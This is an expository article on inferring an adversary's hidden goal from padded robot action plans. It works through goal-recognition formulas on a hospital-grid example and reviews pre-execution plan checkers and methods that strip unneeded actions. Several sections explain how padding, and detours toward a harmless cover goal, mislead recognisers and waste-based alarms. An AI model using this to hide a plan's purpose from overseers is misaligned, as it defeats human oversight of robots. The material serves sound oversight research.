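# Inferring an adversary's true goal from padded action plans given to robots

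## What it means to infer a hidden goal from a robot's plan

Goal recognition is the problem of working out from an agent's actions what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, a program or a machine. Researchers first studied the problem for dialogue systems that had to guess what a user wanted, and later for tutoring software, elderly care and the detection of intruders in computer networks. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) treat goal recognition as part of plan recognition, which also involves working out the agent's sequence of steps.

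An author writes a sequence of actions for an embodied agent, meaning a physical or simulated robot, to carry out. An overseer, who may be a person or a program, tries to infer the purpose of the sequence, either by reading all of it beforehand or by watching the actions as they happen. The author's actual purpose is the true goal. To hide it from the overseer, the author adds padding, which consists of actions that the true goal does not need. Some of the padding may achieve, or seem to achieve, a harmless purpose, called the cover goal.

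Language models can now control robots, so the question is a practical one. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports how models performed on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation episode, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. Using a controller also helps an overseer, because the model can direct it in fairly large steps (go there, pick that up) that a person can read as a list.

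Security research published in 2026, including *When Coding Agents Get Arms* and Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues' *PROTEA*, describes robots that attackers can use to cause harm.

### States, actions, plans and goals

The vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) gives the usual definitions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact not in the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. For example, to open a cupboard a robot must be standing next to it and the door must be shut; afterwards the door is open. Each action also has a cost, which can stand for time, energy or distance.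 The paper, like much of classical planning, sets every cost to 1.

A goal is a set of facts that the agent wants to hold. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a state where the goal holds, with each action possible in the state left by the previous one. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less. A sequence that wanders before reaching the goal is still a plan for that goal, so padding a plan raises its cost but leaves it valid.

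A goal recognition problem then has four parts, which one can write as a tuple (D, s₀, G, O):

- D is the domain: the facts that can hold in the setting and the actions available there, with their preconditions, effects and costs.
- s₀ is the starting state.
- G is the finite list of candidate goals, the ones the overseer considers possible.
- O is the sequence of observed actions, in order.

A plan accounts for the observations O if it contains all the observed actions in the same order, possibly with other actions in between. Pereira and colleagues define the answer as a non-empty subset of G in which every goal has at least one plan that accounts for O. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) treats all the goals in the returned subset as equally likely, so the best possible answer contains only the true goal. Other recognisers return a probability for each candidate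 goal, using formulas given in the next section.

The definition requires the true goal to be in G, the list of candidate goals. This is harmless in a laboratory benchmark, where the experimenters write the list, but it is probably the most demanding assumption in the set-up when an overseer faces a secretive author. If the list omits the author's purpose, a recogniser can only pick the wrong goal that best fits the plan or, at best, flag that no candidate explains the plan well.

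Many recognition methods use a plan library instead of the domain description D. The library catalogues known ways of pursuing each goal, and the method looks for entries that contain the observed actions. Albrecht and Stone note that such libraries are tedious to write and may be incomplete. Padding makes the incompleteness worse, because no library can list every combination of surplus steps an author could insert. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner proposed keeping only the domain description and using a planner to work out which plans each candidate goal would permit. The planner can then compare a padded sequence with more efficient ones, as it would any other sequence.

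### A hospital floor as the running example

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) showed human observers a simulated hospital where robots move forwards, backwards, left and right but not diagonally. The floor had three charging points, which any robot may use, and two MRI machines, which no robot should touch. A smaller version with one charging point and one MRI machine is enough to illustrate most of the theory.

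| Part of the problem | On the hospital floor |
| --- | --- |
| Domain D | An open grid of squares (x, y), with x counted from the left and y from the bottom; each horizontal or vertical move to the next square costs 1 |
| Starting state s₀ | The robot is at (4,6) |
| Candidate goals G | Be at H, a restricted machine at (0,0); be at B, a charging point at (8,0) |
| Observations O | The moves in the written plan, or the moves the robot has made so far |

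A move left from the start has one precondition, that the robot is at (4,6), and two effects: the robot is now at (3,6), and it is no longer at (4,6). Suppose the author wants the robot at H. Then H is the true goal, and B can serve as a cover goal. A step right and then back left is padding whichever goal the author has. A detour through the charging point is also padding if the goal is H, but the overseer might mistake the visit to the charging point for the whole purpose of the journey.

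The grid example is simpler than a real hospital. Like the setting Masters and colleagues assume, it is static, discrete and fully observable, and every action has exactly one outcome. In a real hospital, doors can open without the robot touching them, and grippers can drop things. The example also leaves out objects, so it cannot show how a robot might cause harm by combining things that are harmless separately. It does capture a choice between destinations, and walking to a destination is what current models do reliably.

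### Agents that ignore, help or obstruct the observer

How far an observer should trust the evidence depends on whether the agent knows it is being watched and how it responds. Masters and colleagues distinguish three settings, drawing on Carberry's 1996 review of plan recognition. In keyhole recognition, the agent does not know it is being watched, or knows and behaves no differently. In intended recognition, the agent knows and deliberately signals its goal, as a driver does with an indicator. In adversarial recognition, which they credit to Carberry, the agent obstructs the observer to reach a goal the observer was not expecting.

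Most of the literature concerns the easier settings. In their survey, Albrecht and Stone trace the distinction between keyhole and intended recognition to Cohen and colleagues (1981), and find that the vast majority of methods were designed for an agent unaware of its observer. Six years earlier, Lisý, Píbil and colleagues had made a similar criticism in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (2012). They wrote that most work assumed the observed agent was either indifferent or helpful, although in many security applications it is neither.

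The word "adversarial" also has a second meaning in this field, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2014) defines an adversary as an agent whose plans or goals oppose the observer's, even if the agent is hiding nothing. A thief who has not noticed the camera is an adversary in this sense and a keyhole case in Carberry's, which is why the title uses both words. Catching that thief is weak evidence that a method would work on someone who writes a plan with the overseer in mind.

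When a robot carries out a plan, the party who acts is different from the party who obstructs the observer's inference. The robot may follow its instructions without regard to who sees them, like an agent in the keyhole setting, but the plan's author has already obstructed the inference by choosing the steps. An overseer who takes the robot's movements at face value because the robot has no motive to deceive overlooks the author's motive.

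Masters and colleagues point out that almost any behaviour may turn out, in retrospect, to have been adversarial, because successful deception comes to light only after the agent has reached the unexpected goal, if it ever does. No recognition method removes this difficulty. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample, and overseers who judge their skill by the plans they have caught learn mostly about adversaries who hid their goals badly.

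### Missing, random and misleading evidence

The simplest fault in a record of actions is a missing action. Pereira and colleagues give the example of a plan with five actions, a, b, c, d and e. An observer who records only a and d has an incomplete record, but its actions are still in the right order. In another example, the possible goals are to stack lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The full record of six actions ends with block R being placed on E, which shows that the goal is RED. Without that last action, they write, the inference is no longer trivial.

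Records can also contain too much. If the observer writes down a, b, c, d, e, g, then g is a spurious observation, an observed action that is not part of the plan for the true goal. A record of b, d, h both omits actions from the plan and includes a spurious one. Pereira and colleagues treat a failing sensor that reports things at random as the typical cause. In their formal treatment, the agent follows a plan with no spurious actions, and the noise enters when that plan is observed.

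Padding differs from sensor error because the extra actions are in the plan itself, and the overseer's record of them is accurate. Both leave the overseer with a recorded action that the true goal does not explain, but only padding changes the robot's state. If a sensor falsely reports a step to the right from (4,6), the robot is still at (4,6), and the next reliable reading of its position will contradict the report. If the robot really takes that step, it is at (5,6), the plan's cost has risen by 1, and the next action starts from there. An overseer who sees states as well as actions, as Masters and colleagues assume, can therefore catch many sensor errors by checking that each position follows from the last, but this check cannot detect padding because the robot really takes every padded step.

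The more important difference is statistical. Random errors are unrelated to the goal, so over a long record they point towards B about as often as towards H, and the genuine actions eventually outweigh them. Someone padding a plan knows the goal and can make every surplus step point the same way, so a longer record is not necessarily more informative. Lisý and colleagues found that earlier work missed this distinction even when it dealt with hostile agents. Those studies allowed for gaps in the evidence, but performed the recognition "as if the observations were missing by accident". They left out the agent's reasons for choosing hard-to-see actions, and so also left out whatever an observer could have learned from those reasons.

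Surplus steps do not prove concealment. A robot that drops a dish and picks it up again has added actions that nobody planned. So few dishes reached the rack in the test by Artificial Analysis that clumsiness is probably a common source of surplus steps. An overseer who treats every inefficiency as concealment will stop many robots with nothing hidden in their plans.

### Judging a finished plan and judging one as it runs

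An overseer who has the complete plan before the robot starts has a considerable advantage. Given the domain and the starting state, the overseer can work out what the plan will bring about by applying the actions in order and checking which facts hold after each one. This calculation alone doesn't show which of those results the plan's author wanted. If a plan visits both B and H, for example, either one could be the goal and the other a detour. The overseer still has time to consider which is more likely, and can refuse the plan before the robot moves.

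Having the whole plan helps only if the overseer considers its steps together. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe a household plan in which a robot turns on a burner and then places napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe in the room as it was at the start, but together they may start a fire. The hazards in that work come from careless planning software, not an adversary, and the detector checks whether a plan is dangerous rather than what it is for. A plan can be dangerous though nobody meant harm, and a robot can roll gently up to the restricted machine without doing anything physically risky on the way. Altaweel and colleagues tried both ways of reading a plan in their own defence, with one version that judges the plan in a single pass and another that takes the actions one at a time and updates a record of the surroundings after each.

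In online recognition, an observer tries to infer the goal while the plan is still running. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* defines it as goal recognition with the observations revealed incrementally, so each step is a new recognition problem using the evidence so far. This is usually harder than working from all the observations at once, according to *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023), which scores a recogniser by the share of steps at which it ranks the true goal first. In one of its examples, with ten observations, the true goal ranks first at the fourth, loses the lead at the fifth, and regains it from the sixth to the end, for a score of 60%. An observer who had to act at the fifth step would have acted on the wrong goal.

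For an overseer, timing matters as much as the score, because the answer is useful only while there is still time to stop the robot. On the hospital floor, the written plan shows immediately whether the route ends at (0,0). Someone watching the robot sees it leave (4,6) and move down one square, which brings it closer to both the restricted machine and the charging point.

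## How planning-based recognition works and what padding does to it

When a move fits both candidate goals, as the robot's first step down does, an overseer needs a rule for weighing one goal against the other. Early rules relied on libraries of known plans. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, trace the formal problem to Kautz and Allen's work of 1986. That method looked for a minimum set cover, the fewest known plans that together account for all the observed actions, but it could not rank explanations by probability. Charniak and Goldman (1991) added probabilities in *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition*. Their model uses stored facts and rules to build a Bayesian network, a graph of how the probability of one event depends on others, and then finds the most probable plans.

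A library for the hospital floor would have to hold hundreds of routes even before the author adds any padding. The shortest trip from (4,6) to the restricted machine H takes four moves left and six moves down, in any order, so there are 210 shortest routes. Another 210 shortest routes lead to the charging point B.

A planner can recognize goals without a plan library, but it can also handle recognition problems that are defined by one. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, written in 2009, Ramírez and Geffner (2016) translate plan libraries into ordinary planning domains, which makes library-based recognition a special case of recognition by planning.

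### Keeping only the goals that fit perfectly

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) assumes a perfectly rational agent, which always follows an optimal (lowest-cost) plan. A goal therefore remains a candidate only if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the observed order. To check this, the overseer compares the cost of an optimal plan for the goal with the cost of the lowest-cost plan for it that includes those actions in that order. If the two costs are equal, the goal remains a candidate.

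In one example, an agent is stacking six lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick up T from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. TRAY is the only word with a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions, so the observer infers that TRAY is the goal.

On the hospital floor, the shortest route from the start to either goal takes 10 moves. Suppose the robot steps right, to (5,6). It is now 11 moves from H and 9 from B, so the shortest routes that include this step take 12 and 10 moves. This rules out H and leaves B. If the robot then steps back to (4,6), the shortest route to B, counting both steps, also takes 12 moves, and no candidate remains. One step up from the start would have ruled out both goals.

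An overseer who sees an empty list at least knows that something is wrong, although the list doesn't distinguish padding from a stumble. The result after the first step to the right is worse. If H is the true goal, the method has already excluded it, and no later move can bring it back because the wasted step stays in the record. B remains the only answer for as long as the robot keeps to a shortest route to B.

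Ramírez and Geffner knew that their method only filtered goals without weighing them. Their faster, approximate algorithms let a plan skip observations that it cannot explain. They also suggested extending the method by weighting each goal by the extra cost that the observations impose, and treating goals with a larger extra cost as less probable.

### Ranking goals by cost difference

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* replaced the filter with a probability for every goal. Their example is a "noisy walk" on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, labelled A to F. The agent ends at E, but its path fits no optimal plan for any destination, so the 2009 method would exclude all six. The newer method gives the highest probabilities to A, B and C up to the third step, to C and D after the seventh, and to E alone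 after the eleventh.

The calculation starts from Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal G before the overseer has seen anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observations O if G is the goal. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability of G given those observations, and α is the constant that makes the posteriors of all the candidate goals add up to 1.

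The hard part is the likelihood, and the method gets it from two costs. The first, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that complies with the observations, which means that it contains all of them in order. The other, c(G, ¬O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not comply. Such a plan may still share most of the observed actions, provided it leaves one out or takes them in a different order. The cost difference is

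Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

Ramírez and Geffner then assume a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics in which states become exponentially less probable as their energy rises. Here cost takes the place of energy:

P(O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, O))

P(¬O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, ¬O))

The agent either complies with the observations or doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. That fixes α′ and leaves

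P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ))

If complying costs nothing extra, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. Each additional unit of waste pushes the likelihood towards zero.

The constant β sets how strongly the overseer assumes that lower-cost plans for a goal are more likely than higher-cost ones. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, explain that values above 1 penalise even slight departures from the best plan, while values between 0 and 1 suit an observer who doubts that the agent is rational. For a cost difference of 2, the likelihood is 0.45 if β is 0.1, 0.12 if β is 1, and 0.002 if β is 3. As β approaches zero, all goals become about equally probable whatever the robot does. The overseer has to choose the value, and a low one is probably more appropriate for a robot that often makes mistakes.

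Now suppose the robot goes from (4,6) to (5,2) in five moves, one right and four down. From there it is 7 moves from H and 5 from B, so the shortest route that complies with the observations takes 5 + 7 = 12 moves for H and 5 + 5 = 10 for B. A route that does not comply can reach either goal in 10 moves, so Δ is 2 for H and 0 for B. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119 for H and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for B. With equal priors, the posterior of H is 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.5) = 0.19. The step to the right makes H less likely, whereas the 2009 method would have excluded it.

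The formula gives a likelihood of 0.5 because it compares only the best plan that complies with the observations and the best plan that does not, ignoring how many plans of each kind there are. An agent choosing at random among the 210 shortest routes to B would produce the observations about 5% of the time, because only ten of those routes begin with the five moves that the robot made. Ramírez and Geffner present the formula as an approximation that works well when short plans are much more likely than long ones and the best plan is unique. An open floor does not meet the second condition, because it has hundreds of equally short routes.

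### Compiling observations into a planning problem

An ordinary planner takes a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. It has no input for requiring that the plan include certain actions in a certain order. Ramírez and Geffner therefore rewrite the domain so that including the observed actions in order becomes part of the goal.

The method adds one new fact for each observed action. The first observed action makes its fact true, and each later one makes its fact true only if the previous fact is already true. The last fact can therefore be true only if the agent has taken all the observed actions in order, with any number of other actions in between. The actions' preconditions, costs and other effects stay the same.

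The overseer then runs the planner twice for each candidate. In the first run, the goal is G with the final tick true, and the cost of the best plan is c(G, O). In the second, the goal is G with the final tick false, and the cost of the best plan is c(G, ¬O). The hospital floor has two candidates, so the overseer solves four planning problems. An overseer who watches the robot live has to solve all of them again after every move. The computation this takes is measured in a later section.

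The 2009 version used a similar checklist but made a marked copy of each observed action, and it needed changes to the planner. The 2010 version works with any planner that can handle these goals, so better planners improve recognition without further work.

A padded plan may send the robot back and forth between the same two squares, so the same action appears in the record several times. The method gives each repetition a new name, as if it were a different action with identical effects, and a separate tick. Every repetition therefore counts towards c(G, O), even if it is pointless.

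### Judging by position alone

Most of this calculation is unnecessary when the task is only to travel somewhere. Masters and Sardina simplified it in two stages for path-planning, the problem of finding a route across a map.

They first replaced c(G, ¬O) with the optimal cost of reaching G from the start. If the observed moves are wasteful, no optimal route to G contains them, so the lowest-cost route without them is already optimal and the replacement changes nothing. It also changes nothing if some optimal routes contain the observed moves and others don't. It makes a difference only when every optimal route to G contains the observed moves.

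Masters and Sardina illustrate that exception with London's Circle Line. A passenger boards at Edgware Road, travels as far as Great Portland Street, and may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street. The simplified formula ranks the three equally, since the passenger is on the best route to all of them. The 2010 formula ranks King's Cross highest, because the only alternative is to travel the other way round the circle, and that detour adds the most distance for the nearest stop. Masters and Sardina doubt that this conclusion is valid. The same problem could arise in a single hospital corridor, but it never arises on a route with wasted steps, because the two formulas agree exactly on such routes.

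The other simplification concerns c(G, O). In path-planning, the cheapest complying route consists of the moves already made followed by the best route from where the robot is now. If the robot has made k moves and stands at n, then c(G, O) = k + c(n, G). The number k is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the overseer compares one goal with another. What remains is the position-only formula:

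Δ = c(n, G) − c(s₀, G)

For each possible goal, the method takes the optimal cost of reaching it from the robot's current position and subtracts the optimal cost of reaching it from the start s₀. The goal with the lowest result is the most probable, and the ranking is the same as it would be using the whole record of moves.

Masters and Sardina call this counter-intuitive and give three reasons it holds. The observer knows where the agent started. Each observation reveals the complete state, because on a map the state is just the agent's location. The agent must also travel the parts of a route in sequence, so their costs add up. For tasks with objects, the formula still applies if each observation reveals the full state, or at least every fact that affects the remaining costs. Seeing only an action, such as "turn left", is not enough. An overseer with a written plan and an accurate domain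 description can calculate the state after every step, so this condition is more likely to be met in plan checking than in surveillance.

The ranking is exact, but the probabilities depend on how the overseer converts cost differences into probabilities. Suppose each goal gets a weight of exp(−βΔ), where Δ is its cost difference and β = 1. At (5,2), the position-only cost differences are 7 − 10 = −3 for H and 5 − 10 = −5 for B. The weights are e³ = 20.1 and e⁵ = 148.4, so the probability of H is 20.1 / 168.5 = 0.12. At (2,1), the differences are 3 − 10 = −7 for H and 7 − 10 = −3 for B. The weights are 1,096.6 and 20.1, so the probability of H is 0.98.

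With the same differences, the published likelihood formula, 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), gives H 0.49 at (5,2) and 0.51 at (2,1). It ranks the goals correctly in both places, but it is nearly flat for large negative values and so understates the strength of the evidence. Masters and Sardina found this flattening in their tests and corrected for it by adding 800 to every cost difference. With a constant that large, the formula behaves almost exactly like the plain weights.

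With plain weights the hospital floor becomes very simple. H and B are on the same row and equally far from the start, so the robot's height on the grid makes no difference. In any column x from 0 to 8,

P(H) = 1 / (1 + exp(2x − 8))

The probability is 0.5 anywhere in column 4, 0.12 in column 5 and 0.98 in column 2. Moving one step right at the start has the same effect as arriving at (5,2).

### A loop of twenty steps

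Suppose the robot reaches (5,2) in five moves as before, then makes a 20-move loop back to (5,2) that serves neither goal. The position-only formula gives H a probability of 0.12 both before and after the loop, because the robot is in the same place. Masters and Sardina state generally in *Deceptive Path-Planning* that the probabilities at a location stay the same whatever path the agent took there and however often it returns.

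The robot has now made 25 moves. In the 2010 formula, a route that complies takes 25 + 7 = 32 moves for H and 25 + 5 = 30 for B, while a route that does not comply still takes 10.

| Record at (5,2) | Δ for H | Δ for B | P(O given H) | P(O given B) | Posterior of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 moves, 2010 formula | 12 − 10 = 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 25 moves, 2010 formula | 32 − 10 = 22 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0.28 in a billion | 2.1 in a billion | 0.12 |
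| Either record, position only | 7 − 10 = −3 | 5 − 10 = −5 | not used | not used | 0.12 |

The posterior of H falls from 0.19 to 0.12, although the loop contains no information about the goal. This small shift is a by-product of the formula. Before the loop, the likelihood for B was 0.5, where the curve bends. After the loop, both cost differences are so large that the formula behaves like plain exponential weights, as it does after adding 800. The posterior therefore settles at the position-only value, and another 20 steps would leave it there.

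The probability of the observations given B has dropped from 0.5 to about 2 in a billion, and the probability given H is even lower. The robot's behaviour is now almost impossible to explain if it is trying to reach either place efficiently. The posterior doesn't show this, because Bayes' rule divides by the total and keeps only the ratio between the goals. An overseer who looks only at the posterior sees an 88% probability for the charging point.

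It therefore makes sense to report the cost differences next to the posterior. A large difference under every candidate means that the agent is clumsy, that the author has padded the plan, or that the true goal is not on the list, but these cases can't be distinguished from the differences alone. How much a difference lowers the likelihood also depends on β. If β is 0.1, the same loop lowers the likelihood given B only from 0.5 to 0.12, which might be normal for a robot that drops dishes. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) builds this idea into the recogniser, which adjusts its confidence when behaviour looks suboptimal.

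Ignoring detours is useful in places like airports, where travellers criss-cross the terminal to buy a paper or find a bathroom. Masters and Sardina point out that an observer who knows where a traveller entered can still rank the gates from a single sighting. They accept the drawback that both their formula and the 2010 version rank the gates identically for a passenger who walks straight to a gate and one who zigzags between many gates before reaching the same spot, though one might expect the first to be a stronger suspect.

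### Padding that leads towards the cover goal

A loop returns the robot to where it was, so it does not change the goal ranking. Padding that moves the robot closer to a cover goal has a much larger effect on the ranking with fewer steps.

A robot walks four squares straight down, from (4,6) to (4,2), where it is 6 moves from either goal and the probability of H is 0.5. If it uses two surplus moves to step up and back down, it is still at (4,2) and the position-only probability is still 0.5. In the 2010 formula, the cost difference rises from 0 to 2 for both goals, so both likelihoods fall from 0.5 to 0.12 and the posterior stays even. If the robot instead uses the two moves to step right to (6,2), it is 8 moves from H and 4 from B. The position-only probability of H drops to 0.02, and the 2010 formula gives 0.03.

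The two robots have made the same number of moves, but only the first looks irrational. The second has followed a shortest route to the charging point, so its likelihood given B is still 0.5 and an alarm set to detect waste would not go off. This case is harder for an overseer because the extra steps have a good but false explanation.

The effect does not last, however, because the ranking depends on the robot's present position. When the robot reaches (2,1), H has a probability of 0.98, whether the robot went there directly or visited the right-hand side of the floor first. On its way back it also makes moves that the trip to B does not need. After going from (4,2) to (6,2) and returning, it has made 8 moves and is 6 moves from either goal, so both cost differences are now 4 and the likelihoods have fallen to 0.02. To an overseer who keeps the full record, a detour towards a cover goal therefore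 looks reasonable at first but wasteful once the robot turns back.

A live observer needs the correction to come in time. On this floor, the ranking shifts to favour H as soon as the robot crosses column 4. In other settings, the latest point at which this shift can happen depends on where the goals lie relative to the start, and establishing it requires a proof.

### Counting landmarks

The methods described so far need optimal costs, which are quick to compute on a map but slow to compute when a robot has many objects to handle. Pereira and colleagues avoid repeated planning by using landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. For instance, to put a red block on a tower, the robot must at some point hold the block. An algorithm extracts landmarks for each candidate goal before recognition starts, but it usually finds only some of them because finding all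 of them is as hard as planning itself.

The overseer then marks a landmark as achieved if it appears among the preconditions or positive effects of any observed action. If the record has gaps, the overseer can infer from a later landmark that the agent also achieved the ones that must come before it. A goal usually consists of several facts. For each fact, the overseer calculates the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved, and the goal's completion score is the average of these shares.

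Their example is the puzzle with the words RED, BED and SAD. The observer sees only two actions, lifting E off A and placing E on D. The goal RED consists of four facts:

- R has nothing on top of it: 1 of 1 landmarks achieved
- E is on D: 3 of 3
- R is on E: 1 of 3
- D is on the table: 1 of 3

RED's average is 0.66, slightly ahead of SAD at 0.58 and BED at 0.54. A second version of the score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. A landmark counts 1 if it belongs to one goal, a half if it belongs to two, and a third if it belongs to all three. The scores become 0.58 for RED, 0.44 for SAD and 0.42 for BED, and RED's lead grows from 0.08 to 0.14.

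Useless padding cannot lower either score. An achieved landmark stays on the list permanently, and Pereira and colleagues use this to prove that a goal's completion score never falls as observations are added. If the robot picks up an unrelated block and puts it down again ten times, RED's score stays at 0.66. Pereira and colleagues also prove that, given a complete and accurate record of a plan, the true goal has the highest score, though other goals may tie with it. The proof excludes lists of candidate goals in which one goal is part of another. A padded plan with an accurate record meets the proof's conditions because the robot really carries out the padding actions.

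Padding can produce a tie when it achieves the landmarks of a cover goal. In the same puzzle, the plan for RED puts D on the table, E on D and R on E. Suppose a padded version first places B on E, then takes it off to make room for R. When the tower spells BED, every landmark of BED has been achieved and its score is 1, but RED's score is 0.83 because R has not moved. When the plan is complete, RED also reaches 1, and the scores no longer separate the two goals. An overseer who also looks at the final state can break this particular tie, because the finished tower spells RED.

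Landmark scoring has another weakness on an open grid like the hospital floor. The only squares that every route to H must include are the starting square and H itself, and the same is true of B, so both goals have equal scores until the robot reaches one of them. Walls and doors would help, because a doorway that every route must pass through is a landmark. Landmark scoring is better suited to assembly and household tasks, where some steps must happen before others, than to open spaces.

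Pereira and colleagues also use landmarks to filter the list of candidate goals before another recogniser ranks them. Unlike the scores, this filter can discard a goal permanently, for example when an observed action destroys a fact that the goal needs and no action can restore. The filter never discards the true goal when the observations are complete and accurate, but this isn't guaranteed when some are missing or spurious. A false observation could remove the true goal, whereas a low score would only move it down the list.

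Landmark scores also don't account for action costs. The ten pointless lifts leave RED's completion score unchanged, but they would have driven its likelihood close to zero under the 2010 formula.

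## Checking a complete plan before the robot runs it

Cost differences and landmarks help an overseer judge what a plan is for. An overseer who has the whole plan can also check whether it breaks any rules.

Suppose someone submits this plan for a hospital robot:

1. Pick up linen
2. Go to corridor
3. Unlock store-room
4. Go to ward
5. Put down linen
6. Lift chair
7. Replace chair
8. Go to corridor
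9. Look at noticeboard
10. Go to dock

The author declares that the goal is to have the linen in the ward and the robot at its dock. This may be the true goal or only a cover goal. The robot starts in the laundry, next to the linen, and every room opens off the corridor. The robot has one gripper and cannot drive while holding the chair. It unlocks doors electronically, so it can unlock them with its gripper full.

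### Simulating the plan

Simulating the ten actions gives eleven states, counting the initial one. After the third action, the robot is in the corridor holding the linen, and the store-room is unlocked. At the end, the linen is in the ward, the chair is back in its place, the robot is at its dock and the store-room is still unlocked.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a checker that examines a complete plan before the robot runs it. The checker tracks where the robot and the objects are, what the robot is holding, which objects are hot or sharp, how near people are, and which doors are open. Some of its rules are invariants, which must hold in every state. Others are guards, which must hold just before a particular action. For instance, a chair must be empty before the robot lifts it. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker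 reports the step, the action and the condition that failed. If a fixed number of repair attempts fail, it rejects the plan.

Rules can also cover the order of events. For example, before it returns to its dock, the robot must lock any door it has unlocked. *SLoSa* (2026) writes its safety rules as constraints on the whole sequence of states, using PDDL3, a version of the standard language for planning problems. It also distinguishes plans that cannot run because an action's preconditions do not hold from plans that can run but break a safety rule.

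None of these checks requires the overseer to guess a goal. If the rules forbid the robot to enter the square (0,0), where the restricted MRI machine stands, any plan that takes it there fails, whatever the author wanted. The check also takes little computation, because the overseer simulates one given plan without searching for others.

The checker's guarantee covers only what is in the model and the rules. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which uses a similar checker, excludes from its guarantee omissions in the model, errors in translating the real task into the model, and failures of perception or physical execution. In the linen plan, for example, looking at the noticeboard has no effect in the model, but a real robot with a camera would record whatever is on the board, which might include patients' names.

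Checking a plan against a list of forbidden outcomes also misses any harm that nobody listed. If no rule mentions the store-room, a plan that leaves it unlocked passes. Someone has to write the list before seeing the plan, and a plan's author who has a hidden purpose will probably avoid the obvious entries. The overseer therefore needs a way to notice suspicious actions that break no rule. One option is to look for actions that are unnecessary for the declared goal.

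### Actions that the declared goal does not need

Planning researchers have studied unnecessary actions since the early 1990s, mainly because fast planners produce many of them. Removing these actions makes plans more efficient and easier to explain. The research does not propose using the same methods to look for a hidden purpose; that use is an inference from it.

*A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) defines several degrees of necessity, including these three:

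- An action is backward justified if it is the last to achieve some fact before the goal, or another backward justified action, needs that fact.
- An action is well-justified if the plan fails when the overseer removes that action alone.
- A plan is perfectly justified if the overseer cannot remove any group of actions, of any size, without making it fail.

In the linen plan, unlocking the store-room and looking at the noticeboard are not even backward justified, because neither the goal nor any later action depends on them. The two chair actions are harder to catch. The robot can't put the chair back unless it has lifted it, and if it lifts the chair but doesn't put it back, it is stuck in the ward holding it. Both actions are therefore well-justified, although the overseer could remove them together and still have a working plan. Fink and Yang give a similar example, in which someone fills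 a cup with water, empties it, refills it and puts it in a microwave, and the emptying and refilling can be removed only as a pair.

Deleting actions from a plan produces a reduction if the remaining actions still reach the goal. The minimal reduction is the one with the lowest total action cost. For the linen plan, it is the six actions that carry the linen to the ward and take the robot to its dock.

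### Removing actions step by step

Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, give a simple greedy algorithm for finding reductions. It is greedy in that it accepts every successful removal at once, without checking whether another would have been better. Fink and Yang had published the same method in 1992. It works as follows:

1. Remove the first action provisionally.
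2. Simulate the rest of the plan in order, also removing any later action whose preconditions no longer hold.
3. If the goal still holds at the end, make these removals permanent. If not, put all the actions back.
4. Go on to the next remaining action and repeat until the end of the plan.

The linen plan takes nine trials. Each "go to" action works only from the room where it starts in the original plan.

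| Action removed | Later actions that become impossible | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up linen | Put down linen | Linen still in laundry; restore |
| Go to corridor (from laundry) | All eight | Robot still in laundry; restore |
| Unlock store-room | None | Goal holds; remove |
| Go to ward | Put down linen, lift chair, replace chair, go to corridor | Robot at dock with linen; restore |
| Put down linen | Lift chair, replace chair | Robot at dock with linen; restore |
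| Lift chair | Replace chair | Goal holds; remove both |
| Go to corridor (from ward) | Look at noticeboard, go to dock | Robot still in ward; restore |
| Look at noticeboard | None | Goal holds; remove |
| Go to dock | None | Robot still in corridor; restore |

The algorithm finds the chair pair because removing the lift makes the replacement impossible, so both go in one trial.

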